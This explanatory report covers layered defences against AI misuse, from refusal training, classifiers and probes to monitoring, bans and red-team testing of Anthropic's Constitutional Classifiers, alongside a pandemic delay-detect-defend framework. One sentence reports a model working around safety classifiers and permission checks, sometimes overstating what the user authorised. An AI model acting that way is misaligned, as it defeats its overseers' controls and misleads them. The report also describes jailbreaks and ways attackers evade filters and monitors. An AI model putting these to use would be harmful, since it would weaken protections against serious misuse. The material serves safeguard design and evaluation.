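# Layered defences against AI misuse: how delay, detection and response work and how they are tested

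## What AI misuse safeguards are and why developers use several

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The harms range from online scams to attacks on critical infrastructure and the making of biological weapons. Companies that build the most capable models expect some users to attempt such things, so they use safeguards, which are measures to keep users from getting harmful help from a model. No known safeguard stops every determined user, so developers combine several different ones. If an attack gets past one, another may still stop it. Engineers call this defence in depth.

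A user with no scientific training might openly ask a model for help with a seriously harmful project. The model refuses because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. The user keeps trying for several weeks, and one attempt gets past the training. The model begins to answer, but a separate program checks the answer, labels it harmful and blocks it before the user sees it. Meanwhile, the repeated failed attempts cause a monitoring system to flag the account. A member of the developer's staff reads the history, and the developer bans the user.

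The program that checked the answer is a classifier, a separate model that labels a message or conversation as harmful or harmless. The system that flagged the account is a monitor. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. This user's input got past the refusal training, but it wasn't a jailbreak by that definition because the classifier blocked the answer. Developers also use red teams, which are groups of people or programs that play this user's part and try to defeat the safeguards before a real attacker does.

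In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It therefore expected them to need a universal jailbreak, which is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 40 questions, and each takes five hours to jailbreak separately. That is 200 hours of work, much of it spent on failed attempts that a monitor can notice. A universal jailbreak that takes 20 hours to find cuts the total to about 20 hours. Researchers set different thresholds for how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. Anthropic also noted in 2026 that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, although some unlock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs.

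Developers use several layers partly because one can catch what another misses. If refusal training fails on one harmful request in ten, and a classifier misses one harmful answer in ten, then one request in a hundred gets through both, provided the two failures are independent. But an input that makes the model fail may make the classifier fail too, in which case the second layer adds much less protection than the multiplication suggests. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, test safeguards both individually and in combination, partly because components that work in isolation can have weaknesses together. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one of them fails.

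Relying on a single safeguard has drawbacks. Refusal training alone has not been good enough. When Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) announced a new filter, Claude models had already been trained extensively to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, but they were still vulnerable to jailbreaks. A very strict filter can block legitimate work. Many questions in biology and computer security are dual-use, meaning that the same answer can help a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker, so a filter that stops the weapon maker will often stop the researcher too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026. This allowed it to release the model to people in other fields, but it also blocked biologists with ordinary questions.

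### System, access and maintenance safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards into three classes in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people with access to an AI system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep threat actors, the people or organisations that might attempt the harm, from reaching the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two classes effective over time.

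In the story above, the refusal and the classifier are system safeguards, and the ban is an access safeguard. The monitor is harder to categorise because it blocked nothing itself but produced the record that staff acted on. If staff also use that record to repair the refusal training, the monitor contributes to maintenance as well.

Maintenance is easy to overlook because it has no visible effect on any single conversation. It is a separate class of safeguard because attackers learn. A filter that stopped every known jailbreak on the day of release may fail against a new one a month later. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that the effectiveness of its safeguards might shift as attackers and defenders adapted to each other.

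Real deployments have all three classes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results published in September with the models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists the protections against chemical and biological misuse. Real-time classifiers are system safeguards, and controls on which customers can be exempted from them are access safeguards. A bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses), threat intelligence and a rapid response to new jailbreaks are maintenance. The list also includes security against theft of the model, which belongs to none of the three classes.

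*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts the same measures by where the developer intervenes: on the model (filtering its training data and training it further afterwards), on its deployment (monitoring and access control) or in governance (evaluations before release). Counting evaluations as a safeguard stretches the word, because a test keeps users from getting harmful help only if somebody acts on the result, by delaying a release or strengthening a filter. The Institute's classes have the advantage that each corresponds to a different failure: a harmful answer reaches a user, someone gets access they should not have, or a protection stops working.

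### Threat actors

Threat actors who might misuse AI can be divided into four kinds: novices with no relevant training, skilled individuals, organised groups with money, and states. They need different things from a model. A novice needs guidance at almost every step. A trained biologist already knows the basics and would mostly benefit from saving time and getting help in neighbouring fields. A state may have its own laboratories and specialists, in which case a model is useful only for speeding up their work or doing the work of someone the state cannot recruit. Uplift is the increase in risk, or in the attacker's chance of success, that comes from having the AI system.

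Developers face a wide range of these actors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. A hacktivist using stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The investigators concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. These are the most notable cases the company found, so they provide little evidence of how common each type of actor is, but they are a reason to doubt any plan that assumes lone users will behave like amateurs.

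A claim that a safeguard works is incomplete unless it specifies the actor and the harm. A filter may stop a novice who gives up after an afternoon but fail against a group that can pay people to attack it for months. The AI Security Institute asks developers to start its five-step evaluation process by writing down what their safeguards must prevent. It also advises them to include the threat actors they have in mind and their assumptions.

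Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons specify both who a model could help and what kind of weapon is involved. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy existing kinds of weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can functionally replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, so how dangerous the model is in biology depends on who is using it.

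Anthropic considered the uplift from Sonnet 5, a less capable model from June 2026, limited for people who otherwise could not develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. Developers sometimes exclude an actor or a route to harm outright. In its 2025 report, Anthropic set aside certain threats it thought less likely, did not require strong assurance against them, and admitted it was unsure of the ranking. That choice is legitimate, and readers can dispute it because Anthropic stated it.

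Developers need to define the harm just as precisely. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders routinely do, but its classifiers block other cybersecurity work that the company considers too risky. A red team would therefore expose a failure in the safeguards if it got the model to carry out an attack, but not if it only got the model to find a flaw in a piece of code.

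### Missing capability and guarded capability

A model may fail to help with a weapon because it does not know how, or because safeguards prevent the user from getting what it knows. These two cases can look identical to an outside observer, but they support very different conclusions.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes separate safety arguments for models that lack a dangerous capability and models that have it. If the model lacks the capability, the developer tests it on tasks that stand in for dangerous work, shows that it scores too low to matter, and concludes that misuse safeguards are unnecessary. If the model has the capability, the developer has to attack its own safeguards and argue from the results that they reduce the risk enough. A jailbreak gives an attacker little of use in the first case,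 but in the second it may expose everything the safeguards were meant to protect.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically assess a model's capabilities first. A model that crosses a threshold then needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

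Some of the most capable models now rely on safeguards to prevent serious misuse, according to their developer. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced two products built on one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answered instead. Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The company wrote that, without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities to cause serious damage. In its tests of cyberattack skills, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. This result reflects the safeguards rather than a lack of skill, because Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests, so the result does not show how well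 they would withstand a determined attacker.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement. It says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, the numbers that training produces and that encode all of a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again describes one model in two forms and credits the safeguards with making general release possible.

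Testers need to take care to distinguish a capability the model lacks from one its safeguards block, because a refusal scores zero and looks like ignorance. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1 and took several of its biology results from an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused. The company also acknowledged that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it had treated earlier models as passing it out of caution. Whether a capability counts as guarded is therefore partly a matter of policy, because a developer that is unsure may assume the model has the capability and build safeguards for it.

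Shah and colleagues say that removing a dangerous capability from a model entirely would be ideal, but report that the techniques for doing so remain elusive and may damage useful abilities too much. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless training material, and that people can restore "unlearned" abilities with fairly modest effort. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability also weakens as models improve. Anthropic wrote that its finding that Mythos 5 lacked CB-2 capability was much less clear than for earlier models, and that the version without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

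### Stolen models and misaligned models

Misuse safeguards do not cover the theft of a model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans. The AI Security Institute leaves defences against theft out of its evaluation principles. Shah and colleagues treat these defences as part of computer security, where one aim is to limit how many employees can access the weights on their own.

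Misalignment is also a separate problem. Shah and colleagues use the word for cases in which the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, whereas in misuse the adversary is the user. Some tools, such as monitoring and access restrictions, are used against both. A single incident can also involve both, for instance if a misaligned system recruited a malicious person to help copy out its weights. Milder overlaps have already occurred. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

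## Delay, detection and defence: the framework from pandemic preparedness

Misuse safeguards work at different moments. A refusal slows an attacker down, while a monitor alerts the developer to possible misuse so it can act. A framework from pandemic preparedness, the planning governments do before a major outbreak, helps explain how these safeguards work together. Kevin Esvelt set it out in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a policy paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

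Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was mainly concerned with pandemics started on purpose. He predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to start one alone. No country could reliably contain such a pandemic, so he wanted governments to delay the spread of this ability while they built systems to detect outbreaks and protect people from infection.

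### Delay

Esvelt's delay stage consists of denying people dangerous information and materials, and deterring those who might use them. He put information first because he thought many scientists already had the skills but didn't know which agents could cause a pandemic, and some well-intentioned research programmes aimed to identify those agents and publish the findings. He proposed a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against the small set of experiments that supply this knowledge. He also wanted security experts to review risky research before anyone funds it, and research institutions to insure themselves against catastrophic misuse of their results, so that the risk would appear in their budgets.

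The review has to come early because a scientist who warns the public about a newly discovered danger also informs attackers. Esvelt contrasts this habit of public warning with computer security, where researchers keep a newly found weakness private until a fix is ready.

Esvelt's case against this research depends on an estimate that is hard to check. He calculates that if each identified virus had a 1% chance per year of deliberate release, identifying such viruses would kill a hundred people for every person it might save. He calls 1% conservative, but he bases it on a few historical mass murderers who had the relevant training or could have acquired it. If expected deaths rise in proportion to that chance, they would equal the lives that might be saved at 0.01% a year, a hundredth of his estimate. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower than that would reject his conclusion.

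Denying materials mostly means that companies selling synthetic DNA check their orders and customers. Esvelt expected universal checks to stop people acting alone, but not well-resourced groups.

Deterrence depends on what the attacker wants. Esvelt thinks governments can deter hostile states, and to some extent extremists who hope to coerce others, partly by showing that investigators could trace an attack to its source. Punishment does not deter those he calls "zealots", who want mass death itself. He thinks the only deterrent for them is credible evidence that every attack available to them will fail.

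Delaying measures only work for a while. Esvelt points out that even highly classified information seldom stays secret forever. Delay is meant to give people time to build detection and defence, so it achieves much less if nobody uses the time that way.

### Detection

Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, a warning thirty days earlier comes when there are about a thousandth as many infections.

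Esvelt's main proposal is untargeted sequencing. Laboratories would read fragments of all the genetic material in samples such as airport wastewater, without looking for any particular organism. Software would then search for fragments that become exponentially more common. Esvelt calls this reliable detection because an attacker could not design a pandemic that leaves no such trace. Every biological agent carries genetic material, and every pandemic spreads exponentially.

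Esvelt uses the term "sensitive detection" for tests that look for known genetic sequences. These tests can find much smaller amounts than untargeted sequencing can, but they miss anything not on their list, and an attacker who learns the list can avoid it. Esvelt therefore would not use them as the main alarm. Untargeted sequencing would discover a new threat, and laboratories would then adapt the targeted tests to map its spread.

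Reliable detection can come late, because a single site cannot recognise a new agent until the agent's share of the sample has visibly risen. By then it may have infected many people. A network of sites can detect it earlier, because the same fragments may turn up in several places before they are common in any of them. Esvelt estimated that sampling wastewater at all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, which is a projection rather than the measured cost of a working network.

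### Defence

Most pandemic plans rely heavily on vaccines, which Esvelt expects to arrive too late. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that Esvelt co-wrote, compares the speed of vaccination with the speed of viral spread. In the last pandemic, it took 586 days to develop vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. One later variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its first sequencing. Even the US government's "moonshot" target of making vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new agent would have been too slow for that variant.

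Esvelt would concentrate on preventing infection. Workers who provide food, water, power, law enforcement and healthcare would get protective equipment that they trusted enough to keep working through a very deadly outbreak. He estimates that these workers make up about a tenth of the US population. Governments would also stockpile critical components and identify local suppliers, because water and power equipment may break down while global supply chains are not working.

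Esvelt also recommends better ventilation and lamps that kill germs with ultraviolet light at wavelengths that appear harmless to humans. Unlike protective equipment, which helps only if people wear it, these measures clean the air without requiring cooperation from the people breathing it. When he wrote, experiments had shown that the light kills germs, but nobody had tested how much it reduces transmission between people.

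Defence would depend heavily on detection in a pandemic where infected people had few symptoms for years. Everybody soon notices an outbreak that quickly makes people ill, but in this case protective equipment would stay in storage until a detection system raised the alarm. Gopal and colleagues add that people would also have to believe the alarm, which is difficult when nobody is in hospital.

### Applying the stages to AI misuse

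Esvelt does not apply his stages to AI, but refusals and access checks resemble his delay stage because they make misuse slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed. Monitoring resembles his detection stage. These two comparisons are only meant to aid explanation, while published work supports other parts of the comparison.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on pandemic preparedness, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity to examine how the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. In one of its scenarios, users get around a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its recommendations include a hotline staffed by specialists, auditors inside AI companies and regular emergency drills. The paper covers what a government should do, so its comparison does not directly apply to companies monitoring their own users.

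Toner's AI policy essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, makes a point that closely resembles Esvelt's reason for delay. A dangerous ability appears in the most advanced models some time before it spreads to widely available ones. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", during which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

For the defence stage, Shah and colleagues propose using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly repairing weaknesses in the software that runs critical infrastructure. One of their biological examples, sequencing wastewater to find genetic fragments whose numbers grow almost exponentially, closely resembles Esvelt's reliable detection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes incident response and resilience as necessary, particularly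 where prevention is difficult. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that the United States needs a "digital immune system" of AI that actively fights malicious use, in addition to measures that slow it.

Esvelt's framework has no separate response stage. The idea that somebody must interrupt an attack after detecting it comes from physical security, the protection of buildings and materials against intruders.

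| Stage | Against a pandemic | Against AI misuse | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Withholding information and materials, deterrence | Refusals, filters, access checks | Aid to explanation; Toner on buying time for society |
| Detection | Untargeted and targeted sequencing | Monitoring of users' activity | Aid to explanation; Wasil and colleagues on detection by governments |
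| Response | No separate stage | Blocks, bans, reports, repairs, withdrawal of access | Physical security |
| Defence | Protective equipment, resilient supply, cleaner air | Measures outside the AI company | Shah and colleagues |

In pandemic preparedness, Esvelt wants to delay any attack by years so that governments can build defences, whereas delay at a guarded building means slowing an attack by minutes so that guards can arrive. AI developers can use both kinds of delay. Restricting a new model to a few trusted customers gives everyone else time to prepare, and a refusal that slows one user down by a week gives the developer's staff time to notice that user.

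### The timing condition

A fence only slows an intruder, and an alarm only reports one. Neither prevents a theft unless guards arrive before the intruder finishes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains the consequences for nuclear sites in its *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021). Delay before the first detection does not help the guards, because nobody has called them yet. Detecting an intruder is "timely" only if the guards can respond in less time than the intruder still needs:

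response time after detection < attacker's remaining time

The rule is older than the handbook. *Intrusion Detection Misconception* (Betts, 1990) described how to assemble a protective system by working out the response time, identifying the defensive layers and comparing how long they delay an intruder. A fact sheet from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, likewise advises that facilities should be able to delay an attack long enough for an appropriate response.

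An example with invented numbers shows how the condition applies to AI. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours from the first request to the last useful answer, and the developer needs 12 hours to review a warning and ban the account. Only warnings in the first 28 hours are timely. The monitor has a 50% chance of flagging the attacker at hour 10, a 60% chance at hour 20 and a 90% chance at hour 35. If these chances are independent, the IAEA's method gives the probability of interrupting the attacker as one minus the probability that every timely check fails:

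1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 80%

The check at hour 35 is the most likely to detect the attacker, but it contributes nothing because the developer can't respond in time. If the developer cuts its response time from 12 hours to 4, that check becomes useful and the probability of timely detection rises to 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) = 98%. A safeguard that added eight hours of work after hour 35 would have the same effect. Adding those hours before hour 10 would change nothing, because the attacker would still need the same amount of time to finish after each check.

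An attacker who is interrupted may still succeed, so the IAEA multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards then defeat the intruder. Bans need a similar correction because a banned user may come back with a new account. If a ban ends the attempt 70% of the time, the 98% in the example falls to about 69%.

A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it detects and responds to misuse almost at once, so it easily meets the timing condition. The condition matters more when staff review conversations afterwards. A late warning still has some value, because the developer can repair the safeguard and report the user. Someone who has received every answer may also need months to turn them into a weapon or an attack, which would give the police time to act when the developer no longer can.

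### Independent and shared failures

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises the habit of recommending layers without working out how much protection each one adds. That amount depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently.

If three layers each let through 10% of attempts and their failures are independent, then of 10,000 attempts, 1,000 pass the first layer, 100 of those pass the second and 10 pass the third, so 0.1% succeed. If the same 1,000 attempts instead defeat every layer, 10% succeed and the second and third layers add nothing. Testing each layer alone would give the same results in both cases, although the final success rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

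*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same comparison with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if the layers always fail together. The paper is about techniques for aligning AI systems, not misuse filters, but the same arithmetic applies.

Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes, and even a small shared weakness can account for most of the attempts that get through. Suppose 2% of attempts use an approach that defeats all three layers, and the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still lets through 10% of attempts overall, about 2.05% of attempts pass all three, roughly twenty times the 0.1% that would pass if the layers were fully independent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 2.00%.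 In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) could not show that any two of seven stacked misuse safeguards failed independently, and found that estimates based on testing each layer separately understated how many attacks passed the whole stack.

Adding a mediocre safeguard that fails on different attempts from the existing one can stop more misuse than adding a good one that fails on the same attempts. If 10% of attempts pass a filter, a second filter that misses the same attempts leaves the total at 10%. A cruder check that lets through 30% of attempts, but fails independently, reduces it to 3%. The IAEA similarly advises that an intruder at a nuclear site should ideally need a different tactic to defeat each measure. Some experimental evidence supports combining different kinds of safeguards in AI. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models resisted some attacks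 better when developers removed dangerous material from the training data and added a different kind of protection than when they only removed the material.

### Limits of the analogy

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can change its safeguards or switch it off for every user, potentially within hours. Nobody can switch off a pathogen that is already spreading, so response can achieve more against AI misuse than against a pandemic. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the related point that, while an AI model for biology remains under its developer's control, monitoring turns static safeguards into ongoing ones. Publishing a model's weights removes these advantages, because anyone can then run a copy.

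Withdrawing a model or banning a user does not take back the answers the model has already given. In this respect AI misuse closely resembles the publication of dangerous research, which Esvelt wants to prevent because nobody can undo it. However, a published paper can reach thousands of people at once, whereas a model's answer initially reaches one. A jailbreak posted online spreads more like the paper, although the developer of a hosted model can repair the safeguard so that the jailbreak stops working.

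The comparison is weakest for detection. Esvelt's reliable detection works because every pandemic has to grow exponentially, and AI misuse has no equivalent sign. An attacker may need only a few answers, and the questions may look like those of a legitimate researcher. Monitors for AI misuse mostly have to look for patterns that somebody has anticipated. They are closer to Esvelt's sensitive detection and share its main weakness, since an attacker who learns which patterns a monitor looks for can try to avoid them.

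Unlike viruses, attackers can also deliberately find and combine weaknesses. Viruses do evolve, and Gopal and colleagues note that they can become more transmissible as they spread. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares layered AI defences to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. It also warns that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough by itself because the approach focuses on preventing accidents. The report's *Second Key Update*, published later that year, found that sophisticated adversaries were still getting past AI defences.

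This objection applies less to Esvelt than to the comparison with hand-washing, because he planned for deliberate attacks. But the attacker he describes makes most of the important choices before releasing anything. Someone misusing an AI model can change approach after every refusal, so the number of attempts matters. If 0.1% of attempts pass all the layers, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer permanently bans the attacker after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%. Both figures assume that the attacker learns nothing from failure, so a capable attacker would probably do better.

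## How refusals, filters and access checks slow an attacker

An attacker loses time on every failed attempt, and each extra check raises the number of attempts needed to get an answer. In a hosted system, the developer first checks what kind of account sent the request. A classifier then screens the request, the model may refuse it, and other programs examine the model's reasoning and answer. Developers arrange these checks differently, and some run at the same time. The developer applies another preventive layer long before these checks, when choosing the model's training data.

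### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can remove dangerous documents from a language model's training data before training starts. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways of doing this: excluding documents that contain particular terms, and using classifiers to find material about weapons development or detailed attack methods. If the filtering works, an attacker gains less from a jailbreak because the model contains less dangerous information. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves that information in the model.

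Much scientific text is dual-use, which makes training data hard to filter. If the filter is narrow, the model can still work out some of what is missing from the ordinary science that remains. Broader filtering makes the model less useful for medicine and computer security, and the Forum expects that removing all dual-use content would damage the model severely. The missing knowledge can also return after release if a user supplies a document that contains it or trains the model further. Developers therefore rely more on safeguards that act after release, which they can implement and test more reliably.

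The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists an experimental option called "false learning". The developer trains the model on plausible but wrong information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets an answer fails in the laboratory. A legitimate researcher could get the same wrong answer, and the false material might make the model less reliable on related subjects.

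### From the account to the answer

The first check, on access, uses information about the account, such as the user's identity, organisation and location, to determine whether the person can use the model and with which safeguards. Some developers block users in countries under sanctions, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that people can disguise their location and that sanctions lists match actual threats imperfectly. Common Dreams recounts five cases in which Anthropic suspected researchers of having ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, of hiding their location and identity, or both. Access checks also don't consider what the user asks, so anyone who passes them, including a reputable user with bad intentions, can still send a harmful request.

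An **input classifier** scores how likely each request is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model. A developer can build a simple classifier by asking a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this can be very accurate, but the computing cost grows with the number of messages. A smaller model trained only for classification usually costs less to run but takes longer to develop. Both kinds check only the request, so they can let through an innocent-looking question that leads to a harmful answer.

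**The model's refusal.** The request now reaches the model, which either helps or declines. Developers teach it to decline by training it on examples of good refusals and by rewarding the responses that human or AI graders prefer. A refusal is one of the responses the model can produce, so it involves no separate program and no adjustable threshold. The training changes the model's behaviour without removing its abilities, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the change. Developers can correct weaknesses as they find them, but after many corrections the model may start to refuse ordinary medical questions.

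**Reasoning and activations.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of a harmful purpose. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can produce harmless-looking reasoning and a harmful answer, and careless training may encourage this. A probe avoids this difficulty by using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. It can sometimes flag a problem that neither the question nor the answer shows, but it may miss unfamiliar cases, and developers generally have to retrain it for each new model.

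The last check is an output classifier, which checks the model's answer for harmful content. In some systems it runs while the model is still writing and can stop the answer partway through, although it can't take back text the user has already seen. It can catch harmful content however the request was worded, but it misses answers that are dangerous only in combination with something the user already knows. Anything it misses reaches the user, and the developer then depends on monitoring and response.

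Developers also have to decide whether to tell users that a safeguard has acted. When Anthropic's Fable 5 sends a biology or cybersecurity request to a weaker model, the user sees a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that another restriction in the same model limited its effectiveness without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and critics objected that users should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't. Attackers can learn from visible refusals which attempts have failed. Hiding the restriction prevents this, but a legitimate user may then unknowingly rely on a deliberately weakened answer.

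### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented example of input and output filtering is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that permit some content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbid other content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals.

Anthropic used these rules to produce training data. A model without refusal training wrote requests in each category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translated and paraphrased this material, added known jailbreak styles and generated new attacks. The company combined the results with a large amount of harmless text and trained two classifiers on them, one for requests and one for answers. When a new danger appears, its staff can rewrite the rules and generate new data without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

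The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. In training, each answer has a label *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier tries to predict that label after every token, a token being a word or part of a word. For an answer of *T* tokens, training minimises

L = λ·L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

p_k is the classifier's estimate, after *k* tokens, that the whole answer will be harmful. L_BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold.

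Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. They knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had counted. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions to that standard, though nine answered more than six. When the company required full detail, no report answered more than five.

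The company estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's headline figure is "over 3,000". One report at first looked like a complete success, but this was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

The prototype achieved this by being so strict that it could not have been deployed, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built a second version with smaller classifiers, better training data and rules that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests with kinds of attack left out of its training, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's refusal training alone. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage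 points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, and the second version did not face a comparable test, although people sometimes quote the 3,000 hours and the 95% together.

Anthropic also measured what each layer added, using a random tenth of the prompts from the human trial. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2% and an output classifier to 0.5%. The input classifier made the largest difference, but the sample is unusual because the testers wrote these prompts to defeat the whole system. They often changed the meaning of a question to get it through, which probably explains why even the unprotected model seldom gave a harmful answer. Refusal training would look more useful on plainly worded requests.

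### The 2026 successor

The two classifiers of 2025 worked separately, and the one that read the answer did not see the question. Some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the question. Anthropic tested this design further, at a much less strict setting than the prototype's, and found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions at half detail or better. The people who found these jailbreaks reported that they took an average of 27 hours to find.

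The tricks that get past a filter often make the model less capable. Two attacks of a kind the older design was vulnerable to reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An amateur who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would have little use for a model that gets only about a third of its answers right. The gap between the two results also suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

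Anthropic's first change was an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and the answer together as the model writes. Testers found one jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions, and finding it took 100 hours. The change raised computing costs by half.

To reduce the cost, the company put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier examined all traffic and passed about 10% to the larger one, which made the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time but does not itself cause a refusal, so the developer can set that stage to flag traffic on weak evidence. Testers in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to every question, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

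The final system uses a probe as its first stage. In the paper's worked example, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In training, the probe's score is averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't get an answer flagged. The training also gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. Without that weighting, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings because some of them precede harmful text in the training data.

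In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. There the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and classifier together worked better than either alone. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, which illustrates the advantage of layers that fail on different attempts.

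The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, retested | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
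| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then both combined | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

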